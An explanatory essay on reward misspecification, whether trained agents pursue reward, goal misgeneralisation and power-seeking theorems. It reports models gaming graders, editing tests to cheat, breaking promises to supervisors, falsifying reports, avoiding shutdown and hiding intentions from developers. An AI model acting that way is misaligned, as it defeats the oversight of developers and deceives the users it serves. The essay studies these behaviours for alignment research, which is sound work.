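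Some more recent reward models still show the problem. *APLOT* (2025) tested several on 300 prompts unlike their training data. For each prompt, a language model wrote a number of answers, the reward model picked the best, and a larger reward model judged the choice. With several of the reward models, quality levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 19 answers. With the paper's own reward model, quality kept rising over the whole range tested. That is encouraging, but quality could still fall beyond that range.

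*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. In a run on medical questions, the proxy score and the score on a separate, harder benchmark rose together until about step 240, when the benchmark score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had risen steadily to 72%, but the benchmark score had fallen to about 28%. In a run on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak while the proxy score kept rising steadily.

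These experiments can detect a decline only because the researchers have a second, better measure of quality, and that measure is also imperfect. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward. In the other four environments, they trained a policy on the true reward for comparison. They didn't do so for RLHF because they found that a policy could hack the large reward model too, given enough optimisation.

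## Does a trained agent pursue the reward it was trained on?

The theorems about proxy rewards compare policies by the return they earn. To predict a trained agent's behavior from them, people often assume that the agent tries to get as much reward as it can, both during and after training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on an alignment research forum, Alex Turner argued that this assumption is usually false. There is now experimental evidence on both sides.

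### Reward as a training signal

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. One of his examples is an agent that a person trains by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the learning algorithm adjust the agent's network, so that actions like the recent ones become more likely in situations like the recent ones. The agent was probably responding to trash and bins at the time, so training strengthens those responses. (Turner first wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. He withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general.)

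If the agent later learns that the button causes the adjustments, it could press the button itself, which alignment researchers call wireheading. Turner expects it not to, for two reasons. Training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, and an agent whose goal is to clear away trash has a reason to avoid them, because pressing the button would train it to press the button again.

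In "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", Alex Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value their reward signal for its own sake as their main goal. He also argues that a reward function determines how training changes the network, and doesn't express how good each outcome is.

Turner's example for this second claim is shaping, which he calls in a footnote the most prominent counterexample to the idea that reward represents final preferences over states and actions. The designer who gives s1 a potential of 0.5 in the two-square corridor does so to help the agent learn, not because they want it to be in s1 for its own sake. But exact shaping cancels over an episode, so shaped returns still rank policies as the original returns did. Someone who thinks that reward represents preferences can therefore reply that the total return represents them, even if the reward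 for a single step doesn't.

A common objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness itself. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

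Turner expects reward to be a weaker, secondary value for a capable agent. In September 2023, he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. A model-free method learns which actions to favour without learning to predict their consequences. The essay also mentions two circumstances that might change the outcome. If an agent trains on many different tasks, thoughts about reward could be useful in all of them and so be reinforced more than any skill specific to one task. And if training starts from a pretrained language model, a case Turner had not yet tried to analyse, the network already contains a great deal that reward could strengthen. Both are now normal in training the most capable language models.

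### What the convergence theorems require

A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a learning algorithm ends up with an optimal policy. For Q-learning with a table, the agent has to keep trying every action in every state, and the updates have to shrink at a suitable rate. An agent trained this way would eventually find any reward, however remote.

Turner illustrates this with a drug on the other side of the world that would give an enormous reward. The value iteration algorithm repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours, so the drug's value would spread from state to state until the best policy was to travel there and take it. Real agents don't explore like this. An AI system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit" and give no reason to expect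 wireheading.

The exploration requirement is just as unrealistic for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Policy gradients can improve a model without sampling them all, but they can't directly strengthen behaviour that the model never produces. The same limit applies to the rare answers that a reward model overrates.

This argument invalidates a proof that trained agents will seek reward, but it doesn't prove that they won't. Neural networks generalise, so an agent can come to seek reward in places it has never visited. A language model can also learn about graders and rewards from its training data, so it doesn't have to discover them by accident.

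Even if a theorem's conditions held, the theorem would not determine the agent's goal, because agents with different goals can be equally optimal in training, like the two agents that behaved differently only in the mirror-image corridor.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of this problem comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by collecting a coin. In the training levels, running to the right led to the coin, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a famous case of correct outputs for the wrong reasons.

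Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation. Under their definition, the agent must earn low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there must be easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward function than as the output of an unoptimised policy. The second condition excludes agents that merely break down in unfamiliar surroundings, such as one that bumps into walls at random. *CoinRun* (2023) restates the definition using a true reward, a second reward function that the agent appears to follow, and separate sets of training and test environments.

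According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralisation requires either training environments that lack diversity or a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but stops correlating with it later. If running right reaches the coin in every training level, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin can earn the same return, so reward can't distinguish them. If the designers vary the levels by putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of them, and the agent that runs right misses it there, that agent loses 2% of its reward, which gives training a signal to correct its behaviour.

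The reward in CoinRun was correct. The agent received it for reaching the coin in both the training levels and the new ones, so checking for policy invariance or a STARC distance of 0 would not have revealed the problem.

The result supports Turner insofar as an agent trained on a reward learned to pursue something that merely accompanied it. It is weak evidence about more capable agents, because a small game-playing network has no information about how its designers train it and so could hardly plan to increase its reward. An agent that pursued reward and knew that the coin gave reward would have collected the coin.

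### When it pays to reason about reward

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Turner that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour the reward-seeking policy over time.

An agent that pursues reward can outscore one that pursues the intended task when the reward contains errors. Suppose a program trains a model on 100 coding problems, and the automatic tests for two of them are wrong. A model that solves every problem as intended earns 98 points, while a model that works out what the tests check can earn 100. The same proportion of training examples would have corrected the agent in CoinRun, but here it pushes the model away from the intended goal. More varied problems don't remove the difference in reward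 unless their tests are right. Christiano argues that incomplete exploration could make an agent learn to pursue task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, thinks a perfect match isn't necessary. Reward and task completion may occur together in an agent's first few successes, and the agent may then come to want either one or both. If it mainly wants to complete the task and understands its own situation, it may deliberately avoid circumstances in which one occurs without the other, as many people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes would still soften Turner's claim to say that an agent need not end up trying to maximise reward, rather than that it never will.

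Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Byrnes's story depends on how the errors in the reward are distributed. If the reward differs from the task only in a few extreme cases, such as seizing the reward button, the agent can avoid those cases, but it can't avoid small errors that occur everywhere. In training on human feedback, for instance, a model can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer the human will rate highest. Byrnes replied that training doesn't always lead to the policy with slightly higher reward. Regularisation, for example, favours some settings of a network over others regardless of reward, so it could lead to a policy that earns a little less.

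Wei Dai described how an agent that receives its reward as an input might begin to seek reward. A curious agent would notice the number, see that its own actions affect it, and consider trying to increase it. It might decide against this, but a slightly different network would decide in favour and earn more, so training would push towards that network. Quintin Pope objected that if the agent never tries the new behaviour, no gradient points towards it. Matthew Gray thought that ordinary updates would strengthen the tendency if it were already weakly present in the network.

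Turner answered that agents usually learn simpler responses before they learn to reason about reward. An agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees earns no more reward by also reasoning that lollipops bring reward. This argument is convincing only where the simple response earns as much as reasoning about reward would. Such reasoning can earn more when graders make errors that a model can predict, so the dispute depends largely on how common those errors are.

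Some of the replies concerned whether the point of Turner's essay was new. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes the base objective, which training optimises, from the mesa-objective, which the trained network may pursue. Hubinger wrote that the paper is "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimises for a specified reward function. A co-author wrote that the paper already contained the essay's basic point. Turner replied that the paper still treats reward as an objective, which he regards as a mistake in itself. But they agreed that a trained agent's goal can differ from its reward, so the premise that an agent pursues its reward needs evidence in each case. Turner later reported that this premise remains common among prominent researchers.

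Richard Ngo suggested distinguishing the target of the training algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. He also argued that the two are somewhat connected, since rewarding an agent for lying will tend to make it less honest, even if nobody can predict exactly how each reward changes the network. The choice of reward therefore matters on Turner's account too, but experiments are needed to determine its effect on the trained agent.

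### Agents that plan

Turner considers only model-free methods, which leaves out agents that choose actions by predicting their consequences. The clearest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent. Turner agrees that AIXI explicitly maximises reward, but he doesn't think it resembles any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go, is a more difficult case. It searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches with a neural network trained to predict the results of games. Critics of Turner's essay argue that such a system does optimise its reward, because deeper search corrects the network's errors and finds the moves most likely to win, even when they sacrifice pieces. Turner accepts this for a search that evaluates outcomes by the reward itself, but disputes it for AlphaZero, where most evaluations come from a network that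 has learned what was associated with winning in past games.

Turner imagined an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can foresee that the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze to protect its interest in raspberries. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict this update could also predict the reward, and that a sensible planning agent would go for the blueberry. Cannell is right if the agent evaluates its plans by predicted reward, but Turner's outcome is possible if it evaluates them by values learned from raspberries.

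A model-free algorithm can also train a network that plans. PPO doesn't predict consequences, but a language model trained with PPO can write out several answers and predict which one a grader would accept. Turner's 2023 note limits the essay's claims to certain training algorithms, but whether an agent plans for reward depends on what its network has learned.

An agent that planned perfectly to maximise its return would ignore exact potential-based shaping, in a new environment as well as in the old one, because shaping shifts the value of all its plans equally. The theorem would therefore describe the agent's behaviour as well as the ranking of its policies. It gives no such guarantee for an agent that acts on tendencies formed in training, because shaping may have influenced which tendencies it formed.

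### The same optimum, a different disposition

*EvIL* (2024) states the textbook view that, in theory, potential-based shaping affects only how fast training reaches the optimal policy, not the value of the policy it reaches. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that shaped and unshaped policies converge to the same optimum but "differ during the learning process". If Turner is right that training builds an agent's dispositions from the behaviour it reinforces along the way, two rewards with the same optimal policies could leave an agent with different dispositions.

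Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the goal, and only the northern one is lined with lamps. The designer adds a shaping reward based on a potential that rises along the northern route and is 0 at the goal, which leaves both routes optimal. But an agent that learns from estimates looking only a few steps ahead now gets extra reward early on the northern route. It is more likely to settle on that route, and it may learn to follow lamps. An agent trained without shaping might take either route. In a new maze where the lamps lead to a dead end, the two agents could behave differently, although both earned the maximum return in training under both the original and the shaped reward.

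This is an inference from the theory and from Turner's account of learning, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. With exact gradients, shaping does not change training, so any difference must come from sampling noise, an inaccurate critic or exploration. Once the critic has learned to subtract the potential, the encouragement disappears, and only tendencies formed before then can remain. Later training may also remove those tendencies if following lamps reduces reward in some of the training mazes.

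But that correction weakens as the agent improves. In s1 of the corridor, the average gradient favouring the better action is 0.19 × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going right. It falls from 0.0475 at p = 0.5 to 0.0019 at p = 0.99. If following lamps never reduces the agent's reward in training, there is no correction.

The shaping experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar and those of Müller and Kudenko measured how well agents learned the training task, so they don't test this inference directly. CoinRun shows that agents can learn an accidental correlate, but it doesn't compare a shaped reward with an unshaped one. A direct test would train pairs of agents from the same initial weights, one with and one without a potential that follows a visible feature such as the lamps. Once both agents solved the training mazes equally well, the test would place them in mazes where the feature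 and the goal lie in different directions. It would need several potentials, since one that follows the intended goal closely might improve generalisation.

### The same reward with different instructions

Experiments on language models provide stronger evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what an agent learns. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers on reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, which companies use to train their own models. Training on overt reward hacking made models more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers intend, a model learns to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task.

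MacDiarmid and co-workers also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to permit or request the behaviour that the grader rewards. A model that exploits a faulty test is then following its instructions. The grader can score the answers as before, but the model carries less misbehaviour over to other situations. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy. They cite a 2026 paper in which Jan Dubiński and co-workers warn that common interventions can hide such misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

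In the formal model, the instructions are part of the state, so the two kinds of training aren't strictly the same MDP. But the same answers earn the same rewards, so their ranking doesn't change. Comparing the two reward functions therefore wouldn't explain why the models generalise differently.

This finding supports Turner's claim about what reward is, because the effect of a reward depends on the circumstances in which the model earns it. It is less favourable to his prediction about agents because, if Højmark and colleagues' explanation is right, some of these models learned to pursue the grader's approval.

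### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to measure this tendency. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. It includes models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

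A model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards whenever the developers and the grader agree. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the developers' and the grader's preferences. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the grader's preferences as established facts. They didn't describe these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the description, or might recognise a test and act accordingly.

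The preferences mostly concerned Python style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may assume that users like them too, so the documents always gave the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The gap is the percentage of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions, minus the percentage for the second copy. If these are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap.

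The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Because the method can give the wrong sign, changes between versions of a model are more informative than any single value.

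They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of an OpenAI o3 training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance among the other three authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

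Another experiment used documents about honesty. One set claimed that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task. The next table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
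|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high after the documents about task completion as after the documents about honesty. In the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents about task completion didn't teach it to do so. It largely stopped when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

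Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on the choice between comprehensions and loops. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned the models' cheating methods, so the increase suggests that the models had learned something more general than a particular trick. Kimi K2.5 is less suitable for this test because the documents were about OpenAI, which didn't make that model.

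### What the grader experiments support

These results fit Christiano's expectation that policies which take the grader into account will become more common as training continues. They count against a confident version of Turner's prediction, at least for language models that train on many tasks. They are easier to reconcile with his account of how reward works, because a pretrained model already has concepts of graders and tests, and reinforcement learning could strengthen the influence of those concepts just as it strengthened the trash robot's responses to bins. Turner allowed for this possibility in his essay when he mentioned broad training and pretrained models.

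The experiments don't show that reward was any model's main goal. In the coding tasks, the model completed the task whichever style it chose. In the promise experiment, the grader rewarded the model for completing a task that it also had other reasons to complete. Neither experiment made the model choose between getting the reward and completing the task. One of Højmark and colleagues' examples comes closer to that choice. A user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late checkpoint satisfied the grader instead of the user. They chose that transcript by hand, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

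The trend may not generalise far, because it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or thought for longer, and found that neither explained the change. But the fine-tuning could have altered the models in unmeasured ways, and some models didn't reliably recall the invented facts during complicated tasks.

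Evidence from other frontier models relies less on invented documents. Højmark and colleagues review Anthropic's reports on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is causal evidence that the representation was helping the model earn reward. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

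Reward-seeking makes it harder to judge whether a correction to the reward has worked. If developers penalise lying, a reward-seeking model may learn that graders check for lies, and lie less when it expects a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the benefits of training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Tests of reward-seeking face the same problem. In one transcript, a model recognised that it had to choose between users and a grader, and chose the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

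## How much should alignment work rely on formal results?

The evidence on whether trained agents seek reward is mixed, so it doesn't settle how useful theorems about rewards are for alignment. Researchers who know the theorems well still disagree about whether proving more of them is a good use of time.

### The case for more theory

Joar Skalse, who proved several of the results on interchangeable and hackable rewards, argues for more formal results in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025). He wants explicit, quantitative safety guarantees that rest on assumptions other people can audit. He doesn't think testing alone can give enough assurance about very powerful systems. A mature science of reading a network's internal workings might provide it, but he thinks progress toward one is too slow.

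A guarantee of this kind might state that the best policy under the learned reward loses at most 5% of the achievable return if people's comparisons of runs fit the model's noise assumptions and developers collect a certain number of comparisons. Someone who doubts the conclusion can ask which condition fails. Test results alone don't come with such a list of conditions to examine.

Skalse expects the conditions to fail to some degree, because every method of learning a reward relies on assumptions about human psychology that are never exactly right. Much of his work therefore examines how far a slightly wrong assumption throws off the learned reward. If a roughly accurate model of people leads to a roughly accurate reward, inverse reinforcement learning could draw on the enormous amount of recorded human behaviour. If small errors in the model make the reward badly wrong, he thinks researchers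 should probably give up on the method.

Skalse also answers the objection that reinforcement learning matters less now that language models learn mostly from text. His theory concerns problems in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and a reward function scores them, whatever algorithm trains the agent. A chess program that imitates human games can become slightly better than the best players, but to invent strategies that no human knows, it needs something like reward maximisation, through training or search. He adds that game theory helps explain conflicts between people who have never calculated an equilibrium, and he thinks reward theory could be useful in the same indirect way.

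Skalse describes the setting as covering essentially all sequential decision problems, but notes that almost all of his theorems so far assume a single agent that sees the full state. Allowing rewards and transitions to depend on the whole history would not be enough to represent other agents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent can predict their habits has to choose at random. But even with history included, the standard model always has an optimal policy that never randomises, so it cannot represent this need to randomise.

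A larger gap concerns inner alignment. Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, making the training objective (such as a reward function) capture what people want, and inner alignment, making the trained system pursue that objective. The CoinRun agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin had a correct reward but failed at inner alignment. Skalse concedes that inner alignment may be the bigger problem and that his programme doesn't address it, except perhaps by suggesting what to look for inside a network. His estimate that more researchers could produce a mathematical theory within one to three years covers only outer alignment.

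### Studying what rewards do to a network

Turner rejects this division. He advises researchers to study how training shapes an agent's thinking instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximise. In his view, a reward function helps to build an agent without representing its goals, just as a hammer helps to build a house without representing the architect's design. Other parts of training may matter as much. He suggests, for example, that training on more text about people helping each other could make later training more likely to build on the concept of helping. The experiments with inoculation prompting support him on this point, since changing only the instructions altered what models learned from the same rewards.

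Ngo agrees that the aim is to produce an agent that thinks well, but he considers Turner's advice misleading in practice. He argues that improving reward functions step by step is a very good way to move agents towards the desired kind of thinking, and that developers have few others. The rewards could even depend on the network's internal activity. For instance, a developer might lower the reward when a detector finds internal signs of deception.

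Turner replied that he has little idea how to improve a reward function in this sense, since he doesn't know which rewards produce which ways of thinking. That objection is fair, but it also applies to his own approach, because someone who doesn't know how training shapes a network can't predict whether more text about helping would work either. For now, both he and Ngo would have to test each change by training an agent and looking at the result.

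If an agent does something unwanted, its developers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He expects it to fail eventually, because a sufficiently good planner will foresee that the developers might do this and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. He therefore wants a theory of reward design before such agents exist.

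He has in mind an agent that predicts the consequences of possible plans and uses a learned critic to evaluate them, a design he thinks resembles the human brain. The critic matches the reward function in familiar situations but may not for a plan unlike anything in training. The reward corrects the critic only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself out of its developers' control.

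This design also raises a problem for potential-based shaping. During training, the critic learns V − Φ, so the −Φ in its estimate cancels the shaping reward that the planner expects to collect along a plan. In an unfamiliar state, the critic may estimate −Φ wrongly, which makes a plan look better or worse than it would without shaping. Shaping still leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the agent no longer evaluates its plans by that ranking.

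Byrnes was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, who proposed a reward function that adapts to its users. A neural network would combine measurable signals, such as heart rate or exam results, and adjust the combination in response to feedback. Byrnes objects that tuning a family of reward functions doesn't help if every function in it would make a powerful agent dangerous. He argues that researchers first need theory to find a family with some safe members, and can then use trial and error to help choose among them. He is looking for clues in the innate drives that lead most people to care about others, but says nobody yet knows how those drives work.

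The existing reward theorems can't supply such a family, because they don't cover the motives a reward would produce in an agent. Byrnes doesn't apply the same argument to today's language models, which he thinks inherit much of their behaviour from human writing. But he expects that inheritance to matter less as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

### Power-seeking as a test case

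One line of formal work extends from optimal policies to trained agents, but the researcher who began it now doubts its relevance. It concerns the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others defend. According to this thesis, some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

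*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for optimal policies. In a simple case, an agent can switch itself off, move to square A or move to square B, and it then stays in that state forever. A reward function gives the three states rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The off state has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With nine squares instead of two, staying on is optimal in 90% of the possible orders.

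The general theorem applies the same count to every way of rearranging any reward function's values among the states. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures available after the first include a relabelled copy of those available after the second. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements as the second. An agent that has switched itself off has only one possible future, so in many environments most reward functions favour staying on.

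Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They calculate it by averaging the optimal return over many reward functions, leaving out the current state's reward, and rescaling the result to a per-step value. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In a room with two states where the agent can stay in either, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers.

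"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. The proof covers finite environments in which the agent sees the full state, and the paper leaves learned policies to future work. It also conjectures, without proof, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

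*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal can change its choice. Suppose that for every goal that makes the procedure switch off, n different rearrangements of that goal would each make it stay on, and that no two of these changes produce the same new goal. Then the goals that make it stay on outnumber those that make it switch off by at least n to 1. Many imperfect decision-makers meet this condition, including some that settle for any outcome that is good enough.

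### From optimal policies to trained agents

Training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals, so the earlier theorems don't show what a trained agent is likely to do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to address this by considering only reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue.

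Their proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state the agent can keep returning to. If shutting down was optimal before the swap, it no longer is afterwards, because the agent can now collect the high reward repeatedly. The swap changes only the rewards of states that never occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. If n states are suitable for the swap, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set. With nine suitable states, that is again 90%.

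Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this required. The agent learns a reward function as its goal, drawn at random from those compatible with its training. States and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, and the discount factor is high. No state from training is reachable from the new state.

The discount factor has to be high because a state is suitable only if repeated visits to it are worth more than a single visit to the shutdown state. Suppose the agent can reach a state after 10 steps and return to it every 10 steps. With γ = 0.9, those visits together are worth about 0.6 of one immediate visit, so the swap may not change the agent's choice. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about 9.6 immediate visits.

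The assumption about negative rewards matters even more. In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown once and nothing afterwards. If all rewards were between −1 and 0, as in a task that penalizes the agent for each step, shutting down would give a total reward of at least −1. With γ = 0.9, staying forever in a state with a reward of −0.2 per step would give a total of −2. Shutdown would then be optimal for many goals, and the conclusion could be reversed. The original theorem doesn't have this weakness because the agent keeps receiving the off state's reward forever, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best.

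The least realistic assumption is that training picks a goal at random. Krakovna and Kramar use CoinRun as an example of a compatible set with two types of goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Under their definition, the set is far larger, because it also includes goals that assign arbitrary values to unfamiliar states. If training had picked randomly from this set, agents would have gone in many different directions when the coin was moved. Instead, they ran to the end of the level, so something about the network or its training strongly favoured that goal over most of the others.

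### What counting goals can predict

Turner's doubts go back almost as far as the theorem. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called objective maximisation an unnatural or improper frame for producing the alignment properties people want. He later added disclaimers to the first paper and said it strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what agents optimise. He thinks the second makes this mistake to a lesser degree, and still considers its results informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes.

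In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner went further, writing that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. The essay mainly criticises a related argument that training will probably produce a model that schemes (pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals), because far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to be honest. Turner calls his own two papers irrelevant counting arguments.

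His main example comes from a critique of counting arguments by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using only 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen at random from all that fit the training problems would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. But the network learned to add numbers it had never seen. Counting the functions that fit the data therefore gives a badly wrong prediction of what training will find.

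One reply to the essay is that proponents such as Evan Hubinger don't rely on counting functions. Hubinger says he counts settings of the network's parameters. This is a better basis because many settings can produce the same simple function, and Turner cites evidence that training tends to find functions that many settings produce. But Turner and Hubinger agree that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do the count. The objection therefore removes a reason to expect scheming but doesn't give a reason to rule it out. Turner also excludes models deliberately trained to act autonomously towards goals, and developers now commonly train models this way.

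The philosopher David Thorstad raises different objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it at any cost. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Anyone arguing that AI systems will disempower humanity has to show that agents would pursue power to that extreme. Turner and colleagues offer only their conjecture about resources for this step.

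Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, in the example with squares A and B, replacing the off state with five harmless states makes a harmless choice optimal for five-sevenths of the possible orders.

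Nobody expects a capable agent to fall for this, since it would presumably see that the harmless states hardly differ. But then the number of states on each side doesn't predict what the agent will choose, which undermines the original counting argument too. Defenders of the theorem could answer that most realistic goals concern the outside world, where an agent that stays on can achieve many different things and an agent in Dreamland can't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents want, so it needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

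Thorstad's evidence on that point is weak. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a direct question doesn't show how it would act after extensive reinforcement learning, especially if it can predict which answer a grader would approve.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but argues that the thesis predicts little because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others. The thesis predicts more if agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, argues first that training would give highly capable models broad, misaligned goals, and then that such goals would lead them to seek power.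 The theorems can support the second step but not the first.

### Other ways to justify confidence

The counting arguments leave out how training dynamics and inductive biases determine what a network learns, which is the subject of *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. Inductive biases are whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well, such as the network's architecture or the order of the training data.

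One of its ideas is that a few large-scale measurements might describe the training of a network with billions of parameters, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas. If researchers could write equations for these quantities, they might predict when a training run is heading towards deceptive behaviour and intervene in time. Another idea is that a model might acquire most of its goals during critical periods.

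People who apply the reward theorems often assume that training finds an optimal policy and that the policy carries over to new situations. Success would replace both assumptions, but it wouldn't help to establish that the reward was right. For now, AISI offers mostly questions, and says there is a significant gap between theoretical models and the way developers train networks. Even common techniques, such as normalising the signals between layers, lack a full explanation.

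AISI also acknowledges limits to what learning theory might deliver. Some methods for supervising AI systems come with proofs about an equilibrium, which apply only if training gets close enough to it. Others guarantee good behaviour in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in a thousand and errors are independent, an agent that makes a thousand decisions has a 63% chance of making at least one error. That risk is tolerable for an assistant that drafts emails but not for a system where a single error could be catastrophic.

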